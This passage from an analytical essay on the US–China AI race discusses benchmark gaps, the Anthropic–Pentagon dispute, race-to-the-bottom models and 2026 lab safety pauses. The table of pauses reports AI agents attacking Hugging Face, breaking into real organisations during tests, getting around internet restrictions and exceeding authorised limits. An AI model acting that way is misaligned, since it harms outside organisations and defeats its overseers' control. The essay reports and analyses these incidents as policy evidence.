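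The gap also differs between fields. Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, and ranked above every American model at building attractive web pages. Mathematics was one of Kimi K3's weaker subjects but DeepSeek V4 Pro's strongest, so Chinese models don't all share the same strengths. For someone worried about cyberattacks, the six-month gap on cyber tasks is more useful than an average across fields.

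Some errors may make Chinese labs look further behind than they are. Epoch AI's 2026 update covers only open-weight models on the Chinese side, so it would miss a stronger closed model from Alibaba or ByteDance. This omission matters more as Chinese labs withhold the weights of their best models.

### What every method supports

American models lead the latest overall rankings from ECI, Artificial Analysis, LiveBench and Arena, though Chinese models sometimes come first on individual tests. Since 2023, estimates of how far Chinese models trail have ranged from just over one month, for Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index, to 14 months.

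Estimates differ on whether the gap is growing. Using different tests, CAISI found that it was widening, while AISI and Bloomberg Intelligence found that it was narrowing. Epoch AI's average fell from seven months to four, but this doesn't settle the question because Epoch changed both the models it compared and the rule for matching them. Kimi K2.6 was either five months behind or more than eight, depending on which American model was used as the starting point. A change of two or three months between reports therefore means little unless both used the same method.

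## Whether it matters morally whose labs lead

Anthropic and Amodei think a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one because the CCP governs China and could use whatever Chinese labs build. Critics reply that Chinese labs are not to blame for their government, that Washington also pressures American labs, and that an AI system nobody controls would serve neither country.

### Researchers, labs and the state

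People who say that China must not win the AI race might distrust Chinese researchers, think Chinese labs behave badly as companies, or fear that the Chinese government will take over what the labs make.

Amodei rejects the claim about researchers. He told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had "no beef with talented researchers and engineers, no matter where they work", and that he hoped DeepSeek's engineers would come and work in America. He objected to authoritarian government, and said his view would be "completely different" if China had become more liberal over the previous 10 or 15 years.

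Anthropic criticises Chinese labs as companies, saying they do less safety testing than American labs and copy American models. A lab could stop doing either without a change of government. But the main argument in Anthropic's paper is about the state. The paper describes Chinese labs as "under the jurisdiction and control" of the CCP. Every company is under some government's jurisdiction, but not necessarily its control. Google has to obey American law, but the president doesn't choose its products. The party doesn't seem to direct everything Chinese labs do either, since Liang Wenfeng published DeepSeek's models for reasons of his own. Anthropic's argument depends only on the weaker claim that the party could take control if it wanted to.

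### The evidence for the argument

The argument has four premises:

- The CCP uses AI for repression, and would use better AI for more of it.
- The CCP can make Chinese labs help.
- The CCP would gain more power if Chinese labs led than if they followed closely.
- American power is more accountable than Chinese power.

The evidence of repression is strongest in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China where most Uyghurs live. Anthropic says security agencies there have used facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications on a scale that human officers alone could not manage. People with no stake in the AI industry have reached similar conclusions. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app used by the Xinjiang police and found that it flagged people for investigation because of lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity. The UN human rights office concluded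 in 2022 that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups might amount to crimes against humanity, which China denies. Police built these systems before ChatGPT existed, so they are better evidence of what the Communist Party is willing to do than of how much a frontier model would add to its capabilities.

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations, including AI labs, and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The law also requires intelligence agencies to respect people's lawful rights, but a lab that wanted to refuse would have to rely on courts that answer to the Communist Party. The treatment of Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, is a better guide to the state's power than the wording of the law. In October 2020 he criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities had stopped the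 stock market listing of his finance company, Ant Group, and he largely disappeared from public view for about three months.

Anthropic also says that the Chinese military is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. This shows that the military wants the models, but not that DeepSeek agreed to help, because anyone can download an open-weight model. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, without Meta's permission. Their use of Llama didn't mean that Beijing controlled Meta. American labs, including Anthropic, also work with their own military, openly and under contract, so if military use alone counted against a lab, it would count against them too.

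Censorship is the clearest case of the Chinese state shaping what a model does. Rules in force since August 2023 require AI services offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's app refuses to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. In 2025 CAISI asked models about politically sensitive subjects and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives as the American models tested. CAISI is a US government body and decided what counted as misleading, so the exact ratio deserves some caution. Because DeepSeek's weights are open, other developers can partly undo the censorship. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, published a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions the original avoided. But users abroad who don't know what a model leaves out are less likely to look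 for such a version.

The US government has also begun to take an interest in what models say. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that his administration considers ideologically neutral. The Chinese rules restrict far more people because they cover what the public can use, while Trump's order covers only what the government buys.

The premise about a lead is weaker than it seems, because a government can repress its people without having the best AI. The police in Xinjiang didn't need it to watch Uyghurs, and a government with the second-best models can still read its citizens' messages. If American labs doubled their lead by working faster, nobody in Xinjiang would be freer. The result might be different if Washington doubled the lead by denying China chips, because monitoring a billion people takes a lot of computing power. Amodei accepts that countries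 could still use AI to repress their own people even if none could dominate the others.

A lead matters more for what the Chinese Communist Party could do abroad than for what it does at home. Anthropic gives the example of the Chinese government getting a model like Mythos Preview first and using it for hacking. The case for an American lead therefore depends more on military and cyber power than on surveillance in Xinjiang, although Xinjiang is good evidence of how the party treats people who can't resist it.

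### A test of American accountability

In early 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic give up its last limits on military use. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't see directly how the department used the model, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

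In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei (2026) explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that fully autonomous weapons might prove vital one day, but that current models were too unreliable to run them. He also said surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life.

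Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also threatened to obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government order companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

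Anthropic refused. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, which reached different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. She found that the government's entire justification was a four-page memo, and that the department kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic right after calling it a risk.

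In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority said the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The department had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once it was running on government systems. But the judges thought it was enough that the company trains the model and could in theory send updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government.

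Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

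The dispute supports the claim that American power is more accountable. A company publicly refused a demand from the military, took the government to court and won one of its two cases. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 149 former judges and a group of OpenAI and Google employees were among those who filed briefs supporting the company. It is hard to imagine Alibaba suing the Chinese military, or DeepSeek and Tencent staff publicly supporting the lawsuit.

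But the protection was slow and incomplete. The designations took effect in March, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the one it was reviewing, and Judge Lin's ruling came at the end of August. A smaller company might not have survived that long. Anthropic's refusal also didn't settle whether the military would use AI in these ways. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If one of them accepts "all lawful uses", the law will be Americans' only protection from AI surveillance, and Amodei says the law is out of date.

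American power is also accountable mainly to Americans. Anthropic's limit covered mass surveillance of Americans, and Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. A person in Jakarta can't vote in American elections and gets little protection from that limit. They might still prefer American power to Chinese power, since American courts and newspapers sometimes expose abuses abroad, but accountability is a weaker reason for them than for someone in Ohio.

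### Should labs answer for their governments?

It seems unfair to treat a lab as suspect because of a government its staff did not choose. Amodei says Chinese people would be the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by the CCP, and they have no say in what their government does. A researcher in Hangzhou who wants to cure cancer has done nothing to deserve worse treatment than one in San Francisco.

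The reply is that a precaution isn't a punishment. Anthropic can respect DeepSeek's engineers and still refuse to give them something the state could take from them. But a precaution that harms innocent people has to be worth the harm, so a rule that stops a military contractor from using a model is easier to defend than one that stops a children's hospital.

In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei suggested renting AI models to people in China for work on medicines or cleaner energy while blocking weapons research. Anthropic instead bans all use of Claude from China, which shuts out the cancer researcher in Hangzhou along with the military contractor. The company could argue that it can't always tell who is using an account, but that is a practical reason for the ban and would weaken if checks on customers improved.

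He also gave a reason to treat American and Chinese labs differently that doesn't depend on either government's character. One American law can bind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so each can accept safety rules knowing the others must follow them too. No authority can bind both American and Chinese labs. This would be a reason for caution even if China were a democracy, and a Chinese official could say the same about American labs.

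### Authoritarian or aggressive?

Some critics of Amodei object that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people. They think other countries should worry instead about whether a government is aggressive, since a repressive one might leave its neighbours alone and a democracy might invade them. These critics consider the combination of powerful AI and nationalism more dangerous than either country's political system. Like critics of the race framing, they warn that each country's defensive preparations will alarm the other. They want the United States to work through international institutions such as the United Nations instead of trying to stay ahead.

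The distinction between repression inside China and danger to people elsewhere matters, and Anthropic often overlooks it. But Chinese repression has effects abroad. Anthropic says the CCP hacks foreign governments and companies and exports surveillance technology that helps other autocrats. Foreigners can also care about what happens to Uyghurs without being in danger themselves.

The critics are more convincing when they say that democracies can be aggressive abroad. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation partly because the United States was in "an active military conflict". A country deciding how far to trust American or Chinese AI would do well to consider how each government acts abroad as well as its political system.

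### Power in private hands

Amodei accepts that a few people with very capable AI could be dangerous in any country. He ranks the CCP as the greatest danger, but also lists democratic governments and AI companies, by implication including his own, Anthropic. According to The Decoder's summary, he says democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. His critics doubt that Anthropic follows this rule, citing its partnership with Palantir, a data analysis company that helps the US immigration agency ICE track migrants.

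The Pentagon dispute shows how hard it is to guard against both companies and governments. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, argues that a company can't become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Letting companies refuse any request would let unelected executives decide what the military may do, but a president who wanted to spy on his opponents would face one fewer obstacle if companies couldn't refuse at all.

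Thayer makes a fair point about who should have the last word, but it doesn't justify what the government did. The department could have bought AI from someone else, as Judge Lin said it was free to do. Legislation would address Thayer's concern better than either side's contract would. If Congress limited AI surveillance of Americans, elected officials would set the terms and no company would need a veto.

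### Two hard cases

If a Chinese lab tested its models more carefully than an American rival did, and its models refused dangerous requests more reliably, someone worried about terrorists or accidents should prefer the Chinese lab. Someone worried about the Chinese state would have less reason to, because the state could order the lab to remove the safeguards. Governments can also get different versions by agreement. Monitoring can block requests to the public version of Claude, but Anthropic gave the US government a version in which it couldn't.

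The case is harder when the danger is loss of control, because a system that nobody controls won't carry out the CCP's wishes or Washington's. For illustration, a future in which an American lab leads and keeps control of its AI could score 100, and one in which the leading lab loses control could score 0. If the American lab has a 20% chance of losing control and the more careful Chinese lab has a 10% chance, the American lead has an expected score of 80.

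The value of the Chinese lead depends on how good the future would be if the Chinese lab led and kept control. If that future scores 95, the Chinese lead is worth 90% of 95, or 85.5, so the safer lab should lead. If it scores 50, the Chinese lead is worth 45, and the American lab would be the worse choice only if its chance of losing control exceeded 55%.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who agree on the risks can disagree about who should lead. Both sides should also accept that if the American lab cut its risk from 20% to 10%, its lead would be worth 90 instead of 80, whatever they think of China. A moral case for American leadership is therefore also a reason to demand more care from American labs.

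A lab could have Chinese owners but keep its staff, chips and model weights in Singapore. Anthropic's access rule, as Chhabra described it to the Senate, would treat the lab as Chinese if its majority owner had its headquarters in China. Ownership is a reasonable but imperfect clue to the Chinese state's influence. A parent company in Beijing might be able to replace the lab's managers or demand a copy of the weights. If the owners have no say in running the lab and no access to its models, the state has less leverage, though it could still threaten their other businesses. A lab with American owners and servers in Shanghai might be easier for the Chinese state to reach.

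Testing the claim that the state can command its labs therefore means asking who appoints the managers, where the weights are and whom the police could arrest. Chinese founders are not evidence of state control. If China liberalised, as Amodei imagined, the reason for treating the Singapore lab differently would largely disappear, even though its owners and staff stayed the same.

### What each premise would justify

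The premises support different kinds of unequal treatment, and none of them supports treating everything Chinese as equally dangerous.

| Premise | What it would justify | What it would not justify |
|---|---|---|
| The CCP uses AI for repression | Refusing to supply Chinese police and security agencies, or companies that build surveillance systems for them | Racing to increase the American lead, or cutting off hospitals |
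| The CCP can make labs help | Keeping models that Chinese companies run out of sensitive government systems, and keeping American model weights out of the state's reach | Assuming that a lab already follows orders, or ignoring safeguards that it has |
| A lead would add to the CCP's power | Limits on the chips and models that would give it a military or cyber advantage | Limits on ordinary AI that gives no such advantage |
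| American power is more accountable | Preferring an American lead while courts, Congress and the press can check its use | Exempting American labs or the US government from limits |

Other countries could apply some of this reasoning to the United States. After the threat to use the Defense Production Act, a German ministry could reasonably ask whether Washington could make an American lab act against German interests. If it can, the ministry should be careful about relying on that lab for sensitive work, although it might still judge the American risk smaller than the Chinese one.

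Individual researchers are the hardest case for Amodei's distinction between the Chinese people and their government. China's intelligence law applies to citizens as well as companies, and the state can pressure someone in California by threatening their parents in Chengdu. This risk is a reason for labs to limit how many employees can copy a model's weights and to help any employee who comes under pressure, but it doesn't justify treating a researcher as disloyal because of where they were born.

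## Whether being ahead makes developers and governments more careful

Anthropic's case for an American lead assumes that a developer with time to spare will use some of it for safety. Mathematical models of technology races partly support this, though some show that a long lead can make the trailing country more reckless. There is less evidence from real companies and governments. In 2026 American labs slowed down soon after their AI agents attacked other organisations' computers. US officials have treated both narrow and wide gaps as reasons to hurry.

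### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

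A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the hostility between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. By overtaking, the rival can expect almost *s* − Δ. By letting the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to

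*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

For example, imagine two labs that would each finish ten months sooner if they dropped all their precautions. A one-month lead then counts as 0.1 and a six-month lead as 0.6. If hostility is 0.8, the results are:

| | One-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Lead (Δ) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Leader's safety level (Δ/*e*) | 0.125 | 0.75 |
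| Chance of disaster | 87.5% | 25% |

A leader with a one-month lead would like to be more careful. But if it chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could overtake with a level of almost 0.4 and expect a payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.1 if it let the leader win. The leader therefore has to cut precautions until its rival gains nothing by overtaking. With a lead of eight months or more, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

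Less hostility raises the leader's safety level, as a longer lead does. If hostility (*e*) fell from 0.8 to 0.4, a leader with a one-month lead would double its safety level to 0.25. A policy that holds a rival back but also angers it, as chip controls may do, can lower the leader's safety level even while lengthening its lead. If the lead grew from six months to seven but hostility rose from 0.8 to 0.95, the leader's safety level would fall slightly, from 0.75 to 0.74.

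The number of competitors also matters in the model. Armstrong and his co-authors draw each team's capability at random and average the risk of disaster over all possible leads. With capabilities between 0 and 1 and hostility of 0.8, their formula gives a 59% chance of disaster for two teams and 79% for five. The risk rises because the second-best team is usually closer to the leader with five teams than with two.

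In all these calculations, the lead matters only relative to the time precautions take. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%. If that is right, a lead of a few weeks would leave enough time for them, and a close race doesn't justify skipping them. Amodei, however, wants an extra year or two for safety research, which is longer than the entire American lead. Two people could therefore accept the model and still disagree about whether a six-month lead is long or short.

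*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds luck, so the player with the better technology doesn't always win. Each player either joins a moratorium, with a safety level of 1, or races, with a safety level of 0.85. If racing while the other player holds back multiplies a player's odds of winning by 2.7, an evenly matched player raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73%, while one with a large lead might go from 95% to 98%. Both give up the same amount of safety, but the player with the large lead gains very little.

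### Dangerous laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) looks more closely at the country that is behind. In its model, two countries repeatedly decide whether to deploy a dangerous technology now or wait until they understand it better. If hostility is only moderate, or the country behind has weak technology, that country waits, and the shared risk rises if it catches up. If hostility is high and the country behind is fairly capable, it gambles on an unsafe system, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

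A simplified example with the same payoffs as before shows why. If hostility is 0.8, a country that waits and loses gets 0.2. Suppose it could instead deploy an untested system with a 40% chance of winning, a 20% chance of disaster and a 40% chance of losing. Its expected payoff would be 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.48, so it would gamble. With a weaker system that had only a 2% chance of winning and the same risk of disaster, the gamble would be worth less than 0.18 and the country would wait. It would also wait with the original system if hostility were only 0.2, because losing would then be worth 0.8 and the gamble 0.72.

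A longer American lead may not always be safer. China is a few months behind, its labs are capable, and relations between the two governments are often hostile, which is close to the combination that Stafford and his co-authors find most dangerous. A lead so long that China could not catch up even by taking more risks would reduce the danger. A shorter lead that left China a chance of catching up might increase it, even as American labs became more careful. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, but nobody has shown whether a lead of that length would reduce the danger or increase it.

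Stafford and his co-authors also find that safety research can partly defeat its own purpose. If a new method makes a powerful system less risky to deploy, a country that had been waiting may decide to deploy it. The total risk can then rise, even though each deployment is safer than it would have been without the method.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that competitors take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's last move, so one player's recklessness could spread to the other. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this type. A safe move advances a player one step and costs something, while an unsafe move advances the player one and a half steps but adds to the risk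 of a setback. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and whoever is ahead takes the prize. A setback in that game hurts only the player who took the risk, which is very different from a disaster that harms everyone. Players of such a game also have much less to lose than a country's leaders do.

### What each side knows

A lead can change a rival's behaviour only if the rival knows about it. Armstrong and his co-authors found that a race was more dangerous when teams knew about capabilities than when they knew nothing. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster averages 37.5% if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. It is 63% if each team knows only its own capability, and 59% if everyone knows everything. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or only add risk to a race it would win anyway.

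Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their model, the chance that country 1 beats country 2 is

1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

where *k* is a country's capability minus its safety level, e is the usual mathematical constant and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If country 1 is ahead by 0.1, its chance of winning is about 52% when *m* is 1 and over 99% when *m* is 50. Cutting corners pays much better in the decisive race, so decisive races are usually more dangerous.

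Whether countries should reveal their capabilities depends on this number, *m*. Countries compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut their precautions to get ahead if they discover they are close. In Emery-Xu and his co-authors' main example, openness is safer than secrecy until *m* reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. They expect *m* to be low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when researchers are improving a technology they already understand. If scaling laws make AI progress as predictable as Amodei thinks, the race is probably decisive, with a high *m*, and publishing exact measurements of a narrow gap could do harm.

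Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of them by 1959, and America hurried to build its own. America had acted as if it were behind, but by 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 America had over 1,000.

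Anyone can test a released AI model, but developers use their best models internally first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows how this secrecy makes an agreement to go slowly harder to keep. The longer a developer holds its models back, the larger the lead it can build before a competitor notices and responds, so it gains more by breaking the agreement. ChinaTalk thinks US regulation is heading toward longer holds for safety testing. Such a rule could make each release safer, but it could also make an agreement between developers more fragile unless outside evaluators could see the unreleased models.

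Emery-Xu and his co-authors also find that a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to cut corners. This finding depends on their assumption that autocracies are less concerned about disasters. An American official who wrongly believed that Chinese labs were careless would still have a reason to take fewer precautions.

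### What the labs have promised

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development, whatever its competitors did, if it couldn't provide the safeguards its Responsible Scaling Policy required at each level of capability. Williams and Freund explain this commitment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models."

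Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). For example, if Anthropic found that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon and its safeguards weren't ready, the old policy would have required it to stop, but the new one would let it continue if OpenAI were two weeks behind. In the Armstrong model, a leader similarly takes fewer precautions when its rival is close.

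An Anthropic insider who takes significant responsibility for the change defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post points out that the company could always revise its commitments and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar ones. A critic replies in a comment that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one is still a massive change. The critic is right about the practical effect, because Anthropic would previously have had to rewrite a public promise before it could continue, and now it only has to judge that its lead is too small. It also has a commercial interest in reaching that conclusion.

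In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause doesn't depend on who is ahead, so a Chinese lab that published the weights of a dangerous model could give OpenAI a reason to relax its safeguards even if OpenAI were a year ahead. According to Axios, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, so the clause may change.

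### Did a lead cause the pauses of 2026?

Several American companies slowed part of their work in August and September 2026. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by Reuters, Anadolu Agency, Press Trust of India and ETV Bharat. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

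| Company | What it slowed or stopped | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models close to release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run, until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had critical hacking abilities |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations, and its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests |
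| OpenAI, September | All other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent in training had got around internet restrictions |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests |
| Meta, by September | The release of a Muse model | Meta had safety and security concerns |

The timing suggests that labs slowed down mainly because of incidents and test results, rather than because they felt safely ahead of China. OpenAI first paused in August, just after the American lead had looked unusually short. On 22 July, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Chow wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks.

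OpenAI wasn't clearly ahead of its American competitors either. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the top two places on Artificial Analysis's index, the Associated Press reported. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, Anthropic had just taken first place on the same index with Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, compared with the 53 that GPT-6 Astra had scored earlier that month. OpenAI may have thought its unreleased model was better than both, but holding it back left Anthropic with the strongest model customers could buy.

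Amodei doesn't list America's lead among his reasons for slowing down. He asks every leading company to act as though the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and he says a coordinated plan would preserve the lead.

Leads may still matter, because most of these measures were short or affected only part of a company's work. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A company might accept a two-week delay whatever its position, but refuse a six-month delay unless it was well ahead. To keep its customers and stay out of court, OpenAI also had to stop its agents from attacking other companies, so its response is weak evidence of how it would treat a danger that had not yet caused damage.

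The race models leave out how an accident can change developers' estimates of the risk. In these models, teams know the risk of disaster from the beginning and choose how much to accept. OpenAI and Anthropic learned during the summer that their systems were less controllable than they had thought. A company that raises its estimate of the risk has a reason to slow down even if its lead hasn't changed.

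### The nearest rival is usually American

The leading company's closest competitors were other American companies. On Artificial Analysis's index in late November 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and Meta ranked between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and the best Chinese model, according to Tom's Hardware. If Anthropic had stopped improving its models, another American company would almost certainly have overtaken it before Moonshot did.

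In the Armstrong model, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the second-place team. The original version assumes all teams are equally hostile, but the same reasoning can be applied to each rival separately. Suppose Anthropic is one month ahead of OpenAI, with hostility of 0.2, and six months ahead of a Chinese lab, with hostility of 0.9. If each month of lead counts as 0.1, competition with OpenAI limits Anthropic's safety level to 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, and competition with the Chinese lab limits it to 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. Anthropic has to choose the lower limit, 0.5, and would still have to if chip controls doubled its lead over the Chinese lab.

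Other theoretical work reaches a similar conclusion. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that an industry split among more firms puts more of its resources into speed. By that reasoning, having five leading developers in America increases the emphasis on speed, however far behind the Chinese labs are.

An American lab can lose customers and investors to a domestic competitor as easily as to a Chinese one, and Amodei blames commercial incentives for making a race to the bottom worse. This commercial pressure exists even if American labs have less to fear overall from each other than from Chinese labs. Anthropic, for example, would probably rather see OpenAI win than a company under the CCP's control.

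A better reply is that one government can regulate all the American labs. If a law required each of them to test its models for three extra months, none would lose ground to another. The size of the lead over China would then determine how long a delay the law could impose. The lead would make American labs more careful, but only because Congress or some other body had used it to require more testing. Voluntary coordination can also work, to a lesser extent. When Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators into the company, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

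### How Washington has reacted to the gap

At first sight, American safety policy seems to have been stricter when the country's lead over China was wide and looser when it was narrow, as we would expect if being ahead made governments careful.

| Period | How the gap looked | What Washington did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | No Chinese model had matched GPT-4, which was seven months old | President Biden required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government |
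| 2025, after DeepSeek R1 | Three to six months, by Sacks's estimate | Trump promised to remove barriers to AI development and published "Winning the Race" |
| July 2026, after Kimi K3 | Possibly weeks | Officials debated access to American models, limits on Chinese ones and the promotion of American AI abroad |
| September to November 2026 | Wider again | Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies, and the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls |

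DeepSeek's success did not cause the largest change, the end of Biden's reporting rules. Trump cancelled them on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and Nvidia's shares did not crash until a week later. During the election campaign, when China still looked well behind, Republicans had already promised to repeal the rules.

R1 added to the urgency. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* quoted Sacks as saying that America was "only maybe three to six months ahead". These reactions resemble America's response to Sputnik, the first satellite. Emery-Xu and his co-authors use Sputnik as their example of a close race in public view. After the Soviet launch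 in October 1957, America revived its delayed programme and put a satellite into orbit within four months.

Kimi K3 seemed to narrow the gap further, and people in Washington again thought mostly about competition. Chow listed three questions they were asking: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to get more countries to use American AI. Restricting access can keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but none of these policies would require American labs to test their models more thoroughly.

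By mid-September, newer American models had overtaken Kimi K3. Trump still presented the lead as something to keep rather than as a chance to be more careful. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit. AP reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

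The accord was voluntary, but it was more than Washington had done for safety after R1 or in the first days after Kimi K3. It followed the Hugging Face attack, the pauses and Amodei's call for slower progress, any of which could explain it better than the argument that American companies and officials had room to agree because they were pulling ahead. Reports that the gap might reach nine months appeared only in late November, after the accord and the new chip rule, so officials had hardly had time to react to them.

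The argument over SB 1047, the California safety bill, is stronger evidence that a wide gap is not enough. The state legislature considered the bill in 2024, when Epoch AI's measure of the American lead peaked at 14 months. Opponents still warned that the bill would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, though he gave other reasons. Two years later, people in Washington told Qian that America needed to be further ahead before it could be comfortable with pacing.

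Officials' beliefs about how bad losing would be may matter more than the size of the gap. Rendall and colleagues warn that governments might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind was unacceptable. Bessent's claim that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won roughly corresponds to a hostility of 1 in the Armstrong model. A leader six months ahead would then choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.75, and would need to be ten months ahead before it took every precaution.

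## Safety practice at Chinese labs

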